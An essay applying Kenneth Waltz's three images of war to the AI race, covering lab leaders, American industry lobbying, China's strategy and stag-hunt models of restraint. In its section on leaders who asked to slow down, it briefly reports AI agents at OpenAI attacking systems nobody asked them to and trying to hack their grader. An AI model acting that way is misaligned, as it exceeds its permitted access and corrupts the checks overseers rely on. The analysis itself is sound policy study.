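# Waltz's three images of war and the causes of the AI race

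## Waltz's three explanations of war

In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Kenneth Waltz, an American scholar of international relations, asked, "Where are the major causes of war to be found?" He sorted the answers that philosophers, statesmen and social scientists had given, from Thucydides to the 1950s, into three groups. The first group found the causes in human beings, the second inside particular states, and the third in the system that states form together, with no government above them. Waltz called these views the first, second and third images.

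The scheme also fits the AI race, in which companies or states compete to reach more capable AI first and give up some caution to do so. The race may happen because ambitious or reckless people are in charge, because something is wrong with the companies and governments they run, or because no authority can hold all the rivals to an agreement to slow down. Waltz had reasons for thinking the first two kinds of explanation incomplete, and he claimed less for the third than people often suppose.

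Waltz came up with the scheme in the spring of 1951, as a graduate student at Columbia University who was reading too much too fast for an oral exam and could not see why writers on the same subject kept contradicting one another. At first he called the three explanations "levels of analysis", which is still the more common term. In the preface to the 2001 edition, he credits his wife with the word "image" and argues that it is better. People who think in levels easily come to believe that they may pick whichever one suits the material or their own taste. An image is a picture of how the world works that leaves things out to concentrate on what seems fundamental, and the choice of what to leave out can be wrong.

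Waltz uses the quarrel over who started the First World War as an example. Most English liberals blamed the militarist and authoritarian German state. G. Lowes Dickinson blamed the lack of any real international order, and both liberals and socialists attacked him for it. Waltz doubts that more facts would have settled the matter, because each side chose and interpreted the facts according to its own image of what causes war.

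Each image also implies a remedy. Reforming governments will do little good if war comes from human wickedness, and improving individuals will do little good if it comes from the lack of an authority above states. Waltz compares applying the wrong remedy to taking out the appendix of a patient with infected tonsils.

### Human nature

In Waltz's first image, wars come from selfishness, misdirected aggression and stupidity, and other causes are secondary. The writers he examines most closely here are pessimists, who doubt that anyone can make people better. St. Augustine traced war to original sin, and Spinoza to the passions that overpower reason. In the twentieth century, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr blamed pride, and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau blamed a lust for power that nobody can root out. The optimists agree with this diagnosis and that the remedy is better people, but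 they think people can change. William James wanted to divert warlike energy by drafting the young to mine coal, build roads and wash dishes. Beverley Nichols, a pacifist of the 1930s, thought war would vanish in a single generation if the writer Norman Angell became educational dictator of the world.

Waltz objects that a cause of war has to explain why people fight at one time and not at another, and human nature cannot do this. Human nature was the same in 1910, when the great powers of Europe were at peace with one another, as in 1914, when they went to war, so if it caused the war, it also caused the peace. Waltz tells of a runner who explained a lost race by saying "I ran too slowly." That explanation is correct but useless. A trainer would want to know about the runner's shoes, sleep and pacing.

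Evidence of human viciousness doesn't save the theory either, because each murder can be matched with an act of charity. Waltz does keep the pessimists' warning against expecting too much of reason in politics.

This argument rules out human nature as an explanation because human nature is constant. Particular people differ from one another and come and go, so the argument doesn't rule them out, and Waltz returns to them when he explains how individual wars start.

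### The internal structure of states

Second-image writers look for the causes of war inside the state. The French jurist Jean Bodin thought the best protection against civil war was a foreign enemy whom the citizens could hate together. In 1861 the American secretary of state, William Seward, urged much the same idea on Lincoln, including a possible war with Spain and France. Waltz gives most of his attention to writers who reasoned that if bad states make wars, good states would live in peace.

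Marx, Kant and Woodrow Wilson disagreed about what makes a state good. For Marx it depended on who owned the means of production, for Kant on abstract principles of right, and for Wilson on national self-determination and democracy. But each proposed to end war by making nearly every state conform to his own standard.

Those who wanted to reform states disagreed about how reform should come about. Richard Cobden, the Victorian free trader, was content to leave it to history, though it may then never happen. Others were ready to fight for it. A government that goes to war to improve its neighbours acts as judge in its own cause, against an enemy who feels just as righteous. Waltz quotes Mao Zedong's call for a "war against war" that would abolish war for good, and remarks that a Western liberal could easily have written it.

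The more serious objection is that peace would not be secure even if nearly every state became good. Each government would still have to decide whether to rely on the others, and it could do so safely only if all of them were good, knew this of one another, and stayed that way. Waltz wrote in 2001 that peace on these terms requires "the uniform and enduring perfection of all of them". Friedrich Engels was sure that a socialist France and a socialist Germany would have no quarrel over Alsace-Lorraine, the border territory the two countries disputed. His prediction was never tested, but Tito's Yugoslavia and Stalin's Soviet Union fell out even though both were communist.

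### The system of states

All states, good and bad, live in anarchy, which here means the absence of a higher authority that can enforce agreements, not disorder. Each state judges its own grievances, and any state may use force at any time, so all of them must be ready to meet force or suffer for their weakness. Waltz finds this idea in Thucydides, who wrote that the growth of Athenian power frightened Sparta into war, and in Hobbes and Alexander Hamilton, but he relies most on Jean-Jacques Rousseau.

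Rousseau told a story about a hunt. Five men who can barely speak to one another meet when all of them are hungry. A fifth of a stag would feed each man, so they agree, more or less, to trap one together. A hare would also feed one man. When a hare comes within reach, one of them grabs it and eats, but the stag gets away and the other four go hungry.

On Waltz's reading, the difficulty lies in the hunters' situation as well as in any greed or short-sightedness of their own. Spinoza would have said that a reasonable man sees how cooperation benefits him in the long run, but Waltz holds that reason can also support chasing the hare. The man who spots it may know that he would do best over time by building a habit of trust. He also knows that if he lets the hare go, the man next to him may chase it and leave him with neither hare nor stag. To stay at his post, he would need to be sure that all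 five hunters see their interest in the same way, agree on the method, react alike to every accident, and will hold firm. He cannot get that assurance by improving his own character.

Waltz applies this to states. Rousseau thought that many offensive wars were really "unjust precautions", which rulers took because they expected a neighbour to attack first if they waited. Even a well-governed republic, Rousseau wrote, might enter an unjust war, because a policy that serves all its citizens can still serve only one party's interest in the world at large. Kant later hoped that republics would improve until they obeyed a common law voluntarily, but Waltz thinks Rousseau's point shows why that hope is futile.

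If anarchy causes war, the logical remedy under the third image is a world state. Waltz criticizes this remedy as he does the other two. He calls its logic unassailable but thinks it is unattainable in practice. The more the members of a society differ, the more force it takes to hold them together, and he thinks people might die trying to unite the world, or succeed and find life under the world state worse than death.

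### What starts a war and what lets it happen

In his last chapter, Waltz treats the third image as a permissive cause of war rather than a rival to the other two explanations. A permissive cause lets wars happen without bringing about any particular one, while efficient causes bring about particular wars. He compares this to bank robbery. Most people who want a million dollars do not rob banks, but there would be more robberies if the police were weaker. Explaining why a particular man robbed a particular bank would still require looking at his motives.

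The efficient causes of war in 1914 included Austria-Hungary's wish to punish Serbia for the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and the choices ministers in other capitals made over the next few weeks. The permissive cause was that no authority above the great powers could judge Vienna's complaint and enforce the judgment. A. A. Milne wrote that ten million men died because Austria-Hungary tried, and failed, to avenge one archduke. Waltz sees this as the mistake of looking only at immediate causes, which makes the war seem pure folly and a general promise to settle disputes without force seem an adequate cure.

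The two sorts of cause can also overlap. A government may attack now because it fears what its rival will be able to do in ten years. Anarchy itself then creates the motive, since no one else will protect the government when that time comes. In his later preface, Waltz names the First World War as the book's extended example of this too, a war that broke out partly from fear that a tolerable balance of power would become unfavorable.

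Waltz therefore writes, in the sentence for which the book is remembered, that "wars occur because there is nothing to prevent them". He means this to explain why war keeps coming back. He says it does not explain any given war, whose immediate causes must be the acts of individuals or of states. The argument makes him suspicious of partial remedies, and he observes that Hitler grew more belligerent as the Western democracies grew more inclined to peace. Critics, including Pechlivanis (2012) in *Anarchy and War*, reply that anarchy was just as constant between 1910 and 1914 as human nature was.

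Waltz wrote in 2001 that, "strictly speaking", the book did not present a theory of international politics, though it laid the foundation for one. He published that theory, neorealism, in 1979.

### Racing and war

Waltz set out to explain war. Writing on AI often conflates war with racing, but an explanation of one does not automatically explain the other. The United States and the Soviet Union raced each other in nuclear weapons for decades without fighting directly, and companies race all the time without going to war. "There is nothing to prevent it" may turn out to be a good explanation of why laboratories or governments hurry, but that claim needs a separate argument.

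Two passages in Waltz's book come close. In one, he discusses Cobden's 1849 argument that no country would be safer if every country doubled its armaments, and none would be in danger if every country halved them. People who wonder why rival AI developers don't all slow down by the same amount are reasoning the same way. Waltz answers that this optimism comes from ignoring some inherent difficulties. Each government's policy depends on the policies of the others, and the arithmetic leaves out how any government could count on the others to make the cut.

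The other passage describes the book's most direct route from a technological race to a shooting war. Waltz recalls that after 1945 a muted theme of foreign-policy debate in the United States and elsewhere was whether to drop the bomb quickly, before the likely opponent had built one. He adds that even between two armed states, a temporary but decisive advantage might tempt the state that is ahead to seize the moment and so escape from fear. For this to happen, leaders have to believe that they have a decisive lead that will not last, or that the other side is about to get one. Anarchy alone does not determine whether AI gives anyone such a lead.

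### The images in writing on AI

Few writers on AI appear to use Waltz's scheme explicitly. One who does is Christopher Coker, in *Still 'the human thing'?* (2018), which grew out of Aberystwyth University's annual Kenneth Waltz lecture. Coker asks whether the first image survives once machines share in the decisions of war. He says an image is like a photograph, and Waltz's shows human nature as people understood it in 1959, when they still believed that only humans could play chess, fly a plane or compose music. Since then, science has changed our understanding of what a human being is, and military machines are turning from tools into collaborators. Coker faults Waltz for believing to the end of his life that people's fate depends mostly on their relations with one another and much less on their relations with technology. He then asks whether AI should count as a fourth image.

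He leaves the question open. He reports the hope that robots, free of group loyalty and self-deception, would make better decisions in battle than soldiers do, but suspects it is wishful thinking. He suggests the real danger may be letting machines that are much less intelligent than people make life-and-death choices. He is most depressed by the prospect that machines will learn war by copying humans.

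Science since 1959 does not change Waltz's argument, because his objection to the first image depended only on human nature being the same in 1910 and in 1914, whatever that nature is. But if software takes a real share in decisions to fight, and its makers replace it every year or so, the decision-maker is no longer constant. A change in the decision-maker could then help explain why peace held in one year and failed in another. Waltz said human nature could not explain this, so such a change would strengthen the first image.

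Coker also attributes the security dilemma to human fearfulness. In this dilemma, what one state does to make itself safer makes another less safe and provokes a response. Waltz, following the political scientist John Herz, attributes it to anarchy. Calmer machines might help if the cause is human fear. But if the cause is anarchy, even a perfectly calm machine would have to recommend precautions to a government that has no higher authority to protect it, and neighboring governments would still have to take those precautions into account.

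Coker writes about the conduct of war and says little about the race to build AI. Writers on the race can argue entirely at one of Waltz's three levels without mentioning him. Blaming a founder's ambition is a first-image explanation, and blaming the lack of a world authority is a third-image one. When a writer has not used Waltz's terms, the label comes from applying Waltz's question to their argument and is not evidence that they would accept his conclusions.

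## Leaders, companies and governments as causes of the AI race

The AI race is easy to blame on individual leaders, because only a handful of companies build the most capable AI and the people who run them are famous. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk may hurry out of ambition, because they distrust one another, or because each believes AI will turn out better in his own hands. Heads of state attract the same suspicion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

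Waltz's objection to human nature as a cause of war does not rule out differences between leaders as a cause. Byman and Pollack (2001), in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, use these differences to defend what they, like Waltz, call the first image. They accuse Waltz of attacking a straw man. That is a little unfair, since he was answering writers who did treat human nature as fixed, but the correction is useful because a change of leader can explain why peace follows war. In January 1762 Prussia was close to defeat by Austria, France and Russia when the Russian empress Elizabeth died. Her successor, Peter, idolized Frederick the Great of Prussia and made peace at once, though Russia's place in Europe was the same as it had been a month earlier.

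Leaders do not always matter this much. Byman and Pollack expect them to matter more when power is concentrated in one person. A soldier of Napoleon's ability who joined the French army today would probably not change Europe as Napoleon did. They also expect leaders to matter more when the other pressures on a decision conflict. In 1982 the Foreign Office advised Margaret Thatcher against sending a task force to the Falklands, defence officials doubted that Britain could retake the islands, and the Treasury feared the cost, but she went to war anyway. Leaders also gain influence when circumstances are changing quickly, because one person can act faster than a parliament.

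AI in 2026 meets all of these conditions fairly well. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on Saturday, September 12, the leaders of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. Few legislatures could change position that fast. A frightened public and an approaching election pushed the leaders to slow down, while investors and the fear of China pushed them to keep going. Circumstances were also fluid. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors.

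American chip policy is evidence that individuals have a limited influence on the AI race. Joe Biden's officials tried to keep advanced chips from China. Under Trump, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. The rivalry with China lasted through both presidencies, so it cannot explain the change by itself. But as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* shows, both administrations wanted the United States to win, and the new officials changed how the country competed without reconsidering whether it should.

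Byman and Pollack admit that because they drew their ideas mostly from wars, they may have missed reckless leaders who never started one. This bias is worse with AI, because the best-known founders are the ones who raised the money and raced. If investors and customers select ambitious people to run laboratories, replacing one leader may bring in another who is just as ambitious.

### Leaders who asked to slow down

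In 2026 the leaders' stated wishes changed, which makes a rough test possible. On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei's September essay took up their phrase. One of his reasons was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. The other was an incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Altman and Hassabis agreed by evening.

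If the race came simply from these people's wish to go fast, it should then have slowed. It showed little sign of slowing on September 29, the day Basu (2026) describes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. OpenAI introduced a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Reuters had just reported on Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public, in which the company described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". At the White House, six companies signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding" and that left them largely to police themselves. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only a start.

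In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for the most advanced systems. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported in December that Sacks called it regulatory capture, meaning that a leading company was seeking rules that would serve itself. He had made the same charge in September, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own. Berkowitz reports that Sacks wrote that if they did not, everyone would know the call was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

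This is a poor test of sincerity, because an honest leader who expected the others to keep going would fail it just as a cynical one would. Amodei had also never promised to stop. He wrote that progress would "still seem fast", so releasing a new product doesn't break a pledge. He said that Anthropic could admit embedded evaluators on its own, which it has begun to do, but that limits on pace would need the rest of the industry to take part. Altman postponed OpenAI's public share offering, saying the company had too much safety work to do.

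A better sign of sincerity is support for binding rules that would burden one's own company, and Amodei does reasonably well on this measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and companies to stay liable for harm even when they have obeyed the rules. Someone seeking to protect his company probably wouldn't support these positions, although a rich company can bear the cost of compliance more easily than a poor one.

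Leaders' beliefs may explain the race better than their greed does. Amodei thinks a careful company can lead others to be more careful by its example, which he calls a race to the top. He concedes that this works better if the company is ahead of its rivals, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz says more bluntly that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) so that it can also lead on safety, and that it induces its rivals to race on both. Someone who shares Amodei's belief can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still keep speeding it up.

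The events of 2026 count against the simplest version of Waltz's first image, in which leaders race because they like racing, but they do not show how much any one leader's beliefs matter. To test that, someone would have to take over a leading laboratory intending to stop racing, much as Peter III took the Russian throne in 1762 intending to end the war with Prussia.

### Companies with a government above them

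Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Amodei's company is winning. Karpf attributes the problem to a few unrestrained companies competing for market share and investors' money, and says regulation could change what the market rewards. Karpf does not mention Waltz, but this explanation belongs under the second image because it depends on how a country governs its own economy.

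OpenAI and Anthropic compete under a government that can make one rule for both and punish whichever breaks it, an arrangement political scientists call hierarchy. Their competition is easy to mistake for anarchy because a company that slows down may lose its customers to one that doesn't, much as the hunter in Rousseau's story may lose both the stag and the hare. The hunters, however, had no government above them to make and enforce such a rule.

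The US government used this power on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department invoked export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They did not return until July 1. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the outcome as a de facto licensing system. A government that can force such a withdrawal could presumably also slow work on the models' successors, if it wanted to and had the legal powers.

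Unlike Rousseau's hunters, companies can face legal obstacles to cooperating on restraint. Amodei writes that some agreements between companies to limit their pace would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

The permissive cause of the race between American companies is therefore a decision in Washington, not a condition of the international system. The September accord reflects that decision. It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", Basu notes, and in the meantime makes self-regulation the official response to a run of safety failures. One explanation from American politics is that the industry persuaded the government that China would otherwise win.

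### Who promoted the race with China

The article in Transformer collects the evidence for this, drawing on *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to match it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people.) One official concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook went jogging in Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government. Two years later, called before the Senate over the misuse of users' data, he warned that restrictions on uses such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

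Opponents of regulation later made this argument routinely. When California considered a bill in 2024 to require safety tests of powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, and used it to justify every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Defence contractors who gave the same warning won large contracts. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it an open secret in Washington that attaching the word China to anything will get it done.

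Companies also drew opposite conclusions from the same race. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips so that America could win. Nvidia, which sells the chips, thought America would win by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's view suited its own position, which is a reason to suspect self-interest. But one would also expect this pattern if the rivalry were real and people disagreed about tactics.

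Byman and Pollack describe an older lobby that resembles this one. In the early 1900s, German industrialists and naval officers campaigned for a bigger fleet and made it hard for the German government to back out of its rivalry with Britain. Their coalition formed only after Kaiser Wilhelm II had decided to build the fleet. A few people's ambitions can create an interest group that keeps pushing after the original decision, and changing the leader's mind may then no longer be enough. Amodei and Altman may face a similar problem, because they now ask Washington for a slower pace after their own industry spent years urging it to hurry.

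The lobbying evidence shows who promoted the story and who gained from it, but not that American policy would have been different without them. China's government also gave real cause for the fear in 2017, when it published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe the story. It also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, paid for some of the think-tank work that the article credits with shaping Biden's China policy.

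A claim can be both self-serving and true, so finding out who paid for the advertisements will not establish what the Chinese government is doing. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin strongly criticizes the race story and blames AI laboratories and their investors for its loudest versions, but still calls the competition real and the risks genuine.

### Whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence

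The American side of the race is easy to document. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended that the government start a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The Trump administration opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring a race for "global dominance". By Graylin's figures, American technology companies have committed to invest more than $800 billion a year in AI from 2025 to 2027.

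China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive statement of AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. China's leaders want to use AI in factories, services and government to help an economy with an ageing population. In the five-year plan of March 2026, they promise only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, where being first to invent the technology does not decide who wins. The government also has not pooled the country's computing power under its own control, which a serious state programme would probably require.

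Beijing has also held back its own companies. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, the Chinese government made companies seek approval to buy them. Graylin cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that none had been sold. A government desperate to reach superintelligence first would be unlikely to turn chips away, unless it cared more about building an industry that America could not cut off. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

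The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all say they want to build AGI, and Beijing has an institute devoted to it. The companies spend far less than their American rivals, but this may reflect their limited means more than their aims. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for laboratories with so few advanced chips. It might if they had more. Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, describes Chinese laboratories as fierce commercial competitors, not arms of the state. But he accepts that the state can direct them when it sees a critical national interest, and it has already pushed some to adapt their models to Chinese chips.

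On balance, the public evidence suggests that the Chinese government is pursuing widespread use of AI and has not committed to a sprint for superintelligence. But a government's published plans are weak evidence of what it does in secret, and China's government could change its plans quickly.

If the evidence is right, two great powers living under the same anarchy have so far behaved quite differently, and some of the difference must come from inside them or from their unequal supply of chips. This supports the second image. But it offers only limited comfort to Americans who want to slow down, because a country can catch up without meaning to race. Washington worries about how far behind China is, whatever China's aims, and Graylin estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three.

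### A coalition of democracies

If the danger lies in bad governments, one remedy is to make sure that good ones win. Amodei proposed something like this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente strategy" and credited it to a draft from the think tank RAND. A group of allied countries would develop AI quickly and keep the key chips from their rivals. According to Transformer, authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies and share in AI's economic benefits, or face a military made superior by AI. In Waltz's terms, which Amodei does not use, this is a second-image remedy, because it relies on the character of the states that hold power for safety.

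Waltz's warning about governments that fight to improve their neighbours also applies to the entente. Its members would be judging their own cause, even though they would not be waging war. Leaders in Beijing would hear an ultimatum with a rough deadline, which would give them a motive to act before then. The members would also have to stay good, because once the coalition had an overwhelming lead, nobody outside it would be strong enough to oppose them if they did not.

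The best defence is that no impartial judge is available, and if some government is going to lead in AI anyway, it is better to have one that voters can remove and courts can restrain. Amodei has also tried to address the worry that good states may go bad. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he asked for legislation to stop democracies from abusing AI against their own citizens, and for "guardrails for everyone".

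A lead can also allow caution, since companies two years ahead of their rivals could spend one of those years on safety and still be in front. A coalition can gain a lead by slowing its rival down, without speeding up its own work, which is the argument for export controls. In January, Amodei judged China to be several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity.

Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects will pull ahead if they slow by more. He also hoped that slowing down might give "even an extra year or two" to make AI safe. If Graylin is right about the gap, the lead allows only two or three months of that. Graylin adds that the gap narrowed while Washington was tightening its controls. Amodei could answer that it would have narrowed faster without them, though nobody can check this. Mowshowitz agrees with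 Amodei that America's advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions, but a year or two would require a larger one, so most of that time would have to come from an agreement with Beijing.

Amodei's present proposals go some way towards this. He wants companies to accept embedded evaluators, democratic governments and their industries to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek coordination with China on safety. None of these steps requires China to become a democracy first. But he has kept much of the entente. He still supports export controls and rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He is therefore asking China to cooperate on safety with the United States while the United States intends to stay ahead of it.

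Washington has taken up only part of this. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. By the start of October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

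## The absence of a world authority as a cause of the AI race

The third-image explanation of the AI race is that the United States and China might race even if careful people ran every leading laboratory and both governments wanted AI to develop slowly. No court or police force could hold either government to a promise to slow down, and neither could be sure what the other intended, or would intend under its next leader. If both also believed that whoever built superintelligence first could dominate everyone else, a government that kept its promise would be relying on its rival's good faith for its survival.

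The absence of a world authority, which Waltz calls anarchy, is only a permissive cause of the AI race, as it is of war in his account. Anarchy makes a race possible, but distrust alone doesn't produce one. Governments routinely distrust one another without racing to improve their postal services, for example. The AI race depends mainly on leaders' belief that one country could gain a decisive lead and that coming second would be intolerable.

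*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) comes close to Waltz's argument, though it doesn't present it as his. It argues that in a system with "no central authority", states compete to protect themselves rather than out of "a desire for dominance". It also says that a lead in AI might let a state destroy a rival's critical infrastructure by cyberattack, though the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Or a lead might give the state a "strategic monopoly", by letting it find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers or stop the rival's missiles in flight.

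Rendall and colleagues warn that this prospect could set off an intense security dilemma. They use "anarchy" much as Waltz does, but don't sort causes by his images. They observe that a government can stop its own companies from skimping on safety, but that doing this across borders is much harder. Even governments that mean to be responsible will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may then decide the outcome for all.

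Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies shows how the dilemma works. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) notes that he wrote of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He wanted to protect democracies, but officials in Beijing or Moscow could reasonably see a plan to bring down their governments.

American planning documents may have the same effect. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends a diplomatic channel with China on AI. It also recommends rehearsing how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first. These precautions are understandable for a country that has no world authority to turn to for help, but a Chinese planner who read them would have good reason to hurry.

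### How shared danger changes the game

A made-up example shows why it matters whether AI also endangers the country that builds it. Two states each choose to restrain themselves or to race. The numbers show how much each state likes an outcome, and *c* is the harm to both states from the risk of losing control of AI if either one races.

| Outcome | No shared danger | Shared danger *c* | *c* = 2 |
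|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 each | 4 each | 4 each |
| One races alone | racer 5, other 0 | racer 5 − *c*, other −*c* | racer 3, other −2 |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 − *c* each | 0 each |

Without the danger, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets 5 instead of 4 by racing if the other restrains itself, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, though each would get 4 if both restrained themselves.

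If the other state restrains itself, the danger lowers the payoff from racing to 5 − *c*, which is less than the 4 from restraint when *c* is above 1. If the other state races, racing is still better by 2, because the danger is present either way. The game then becomes a stag hunt, in which each state wants to do whatever the other does.

Let *p* be the probability that one state assigns to the other restraining itself. The expected payoff is then 4*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) for restraint and 3*p* + 2 − *c* for racing. Restraint is at least as good as racing when *p* is at least 2/(*c* + 1). This threshold is two thirds when *c* is 2 and one fifth when *c* is 9.

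So shared danger makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If *c* is 2 and each government puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 60 percent, both will race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Inspections that raised the figure to 70 percent would lead both to hold back, even with no one to enforce a treaty. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections alone would be useless, since a government certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by racing.

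The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the same approach, with a probability of doom in place of a fixed cost. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom passes 10 percent. The essay correctly adds that this threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race to a rival, but the fear of losing still affects how much trust a state needs. In the example above, if restraining alone were worth −2 instead of 0 before counting the danger, the required probability at *c* = 2 would rise from two thirds to four fifths.

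A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is much bleaker. It describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but race anyway, because all share the danger while only the winner gets the prize. This follows if restraint means "guaranteed defeat". But restraint guarantees defeat only when the other side is sure to race, and an agreement would try to change that.

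### How much trust restraint would need

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence is a terrible idea even on the assumptions that seem to favor it. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about survival. They cite Waltz's 1979 book for the general approach. A rival that foresaw this advantage might attack before the project was finished. Losing control of a machine able to defeat every army would be catastrophic, and the sudden leap needed for such a lead would leave little time to learn how to control it. The few people in charge of the machine could also overpower the rest of their own government.

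Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. In their sample numbers, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and restraining alone 0. A state would then restrain if it saw more than a one-in-nine chance that the other would. This threshold looks optimistic, because restraining alone is only slightly worse than racing together in these numbers, while they assume that the loser ends up at the winner's mercy. The numbers fit that assumption only if the race itself is nearly as deadly as defeat, as they believe it is.

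In another, less comforting example of theirs, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America holds back. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build its own despite the danger to everyone. Verification could help here too, by lowering the perceived chance that China will build one to below 10 percent.

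*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two states without assuming that it must be a stag hunt. Each state either races or pauses, where pausing means putting safety first without giving up on superintelligence. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely, and also on the gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about the technology.

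For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty, the model's formulas give a fairly wide range in which trust matters. If catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they may both race or both pause, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races. That never happens in the simple example, where pausing alone does nothing to reduce the danger. In the model, a state that pauses while its rival races still has about an 18 percent chance of winning, and its win would be safe. That chance seems high for a state that has stopped.

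A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a safe win, the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the winner still takes everything but the uncertainty doubles, they fall instead to about 0.8 and 2.2. Leaders who grow more confident that superintelligence is within reach will therefore be more tempted to race, unless they also grow more afraid of it.

Amodei argues that a lead allows caution. In the model, a state that is well ahead may indeed choose to pause, but the state behind it may then race to catch up.

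Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is still limited but growing, because experts, voters and governments have become more worried since 2023. Their evidence includes open letters, polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. Root (2026) is similarly cautious in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finding only that shared existential risks "could create conditions for cooperation". But the game depends on what decision-makers believe, and Trump has sent mixed signals that would make it hard for a Chinese official to judge the chance of American restraint. CNAS notes that he and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, yet by October he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety.

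### Checking on a rival

Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about verification. Satellites can detect the enormous data centres that a superintelligence project would currently need, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further evidence. Katzke and Futerman admit that inspectors may also learn military secrets, a common reason arms treaties fail. But they expect a superintelligence project to be distinct from ordinary AI, so inspectors could leave most of the economy alone.

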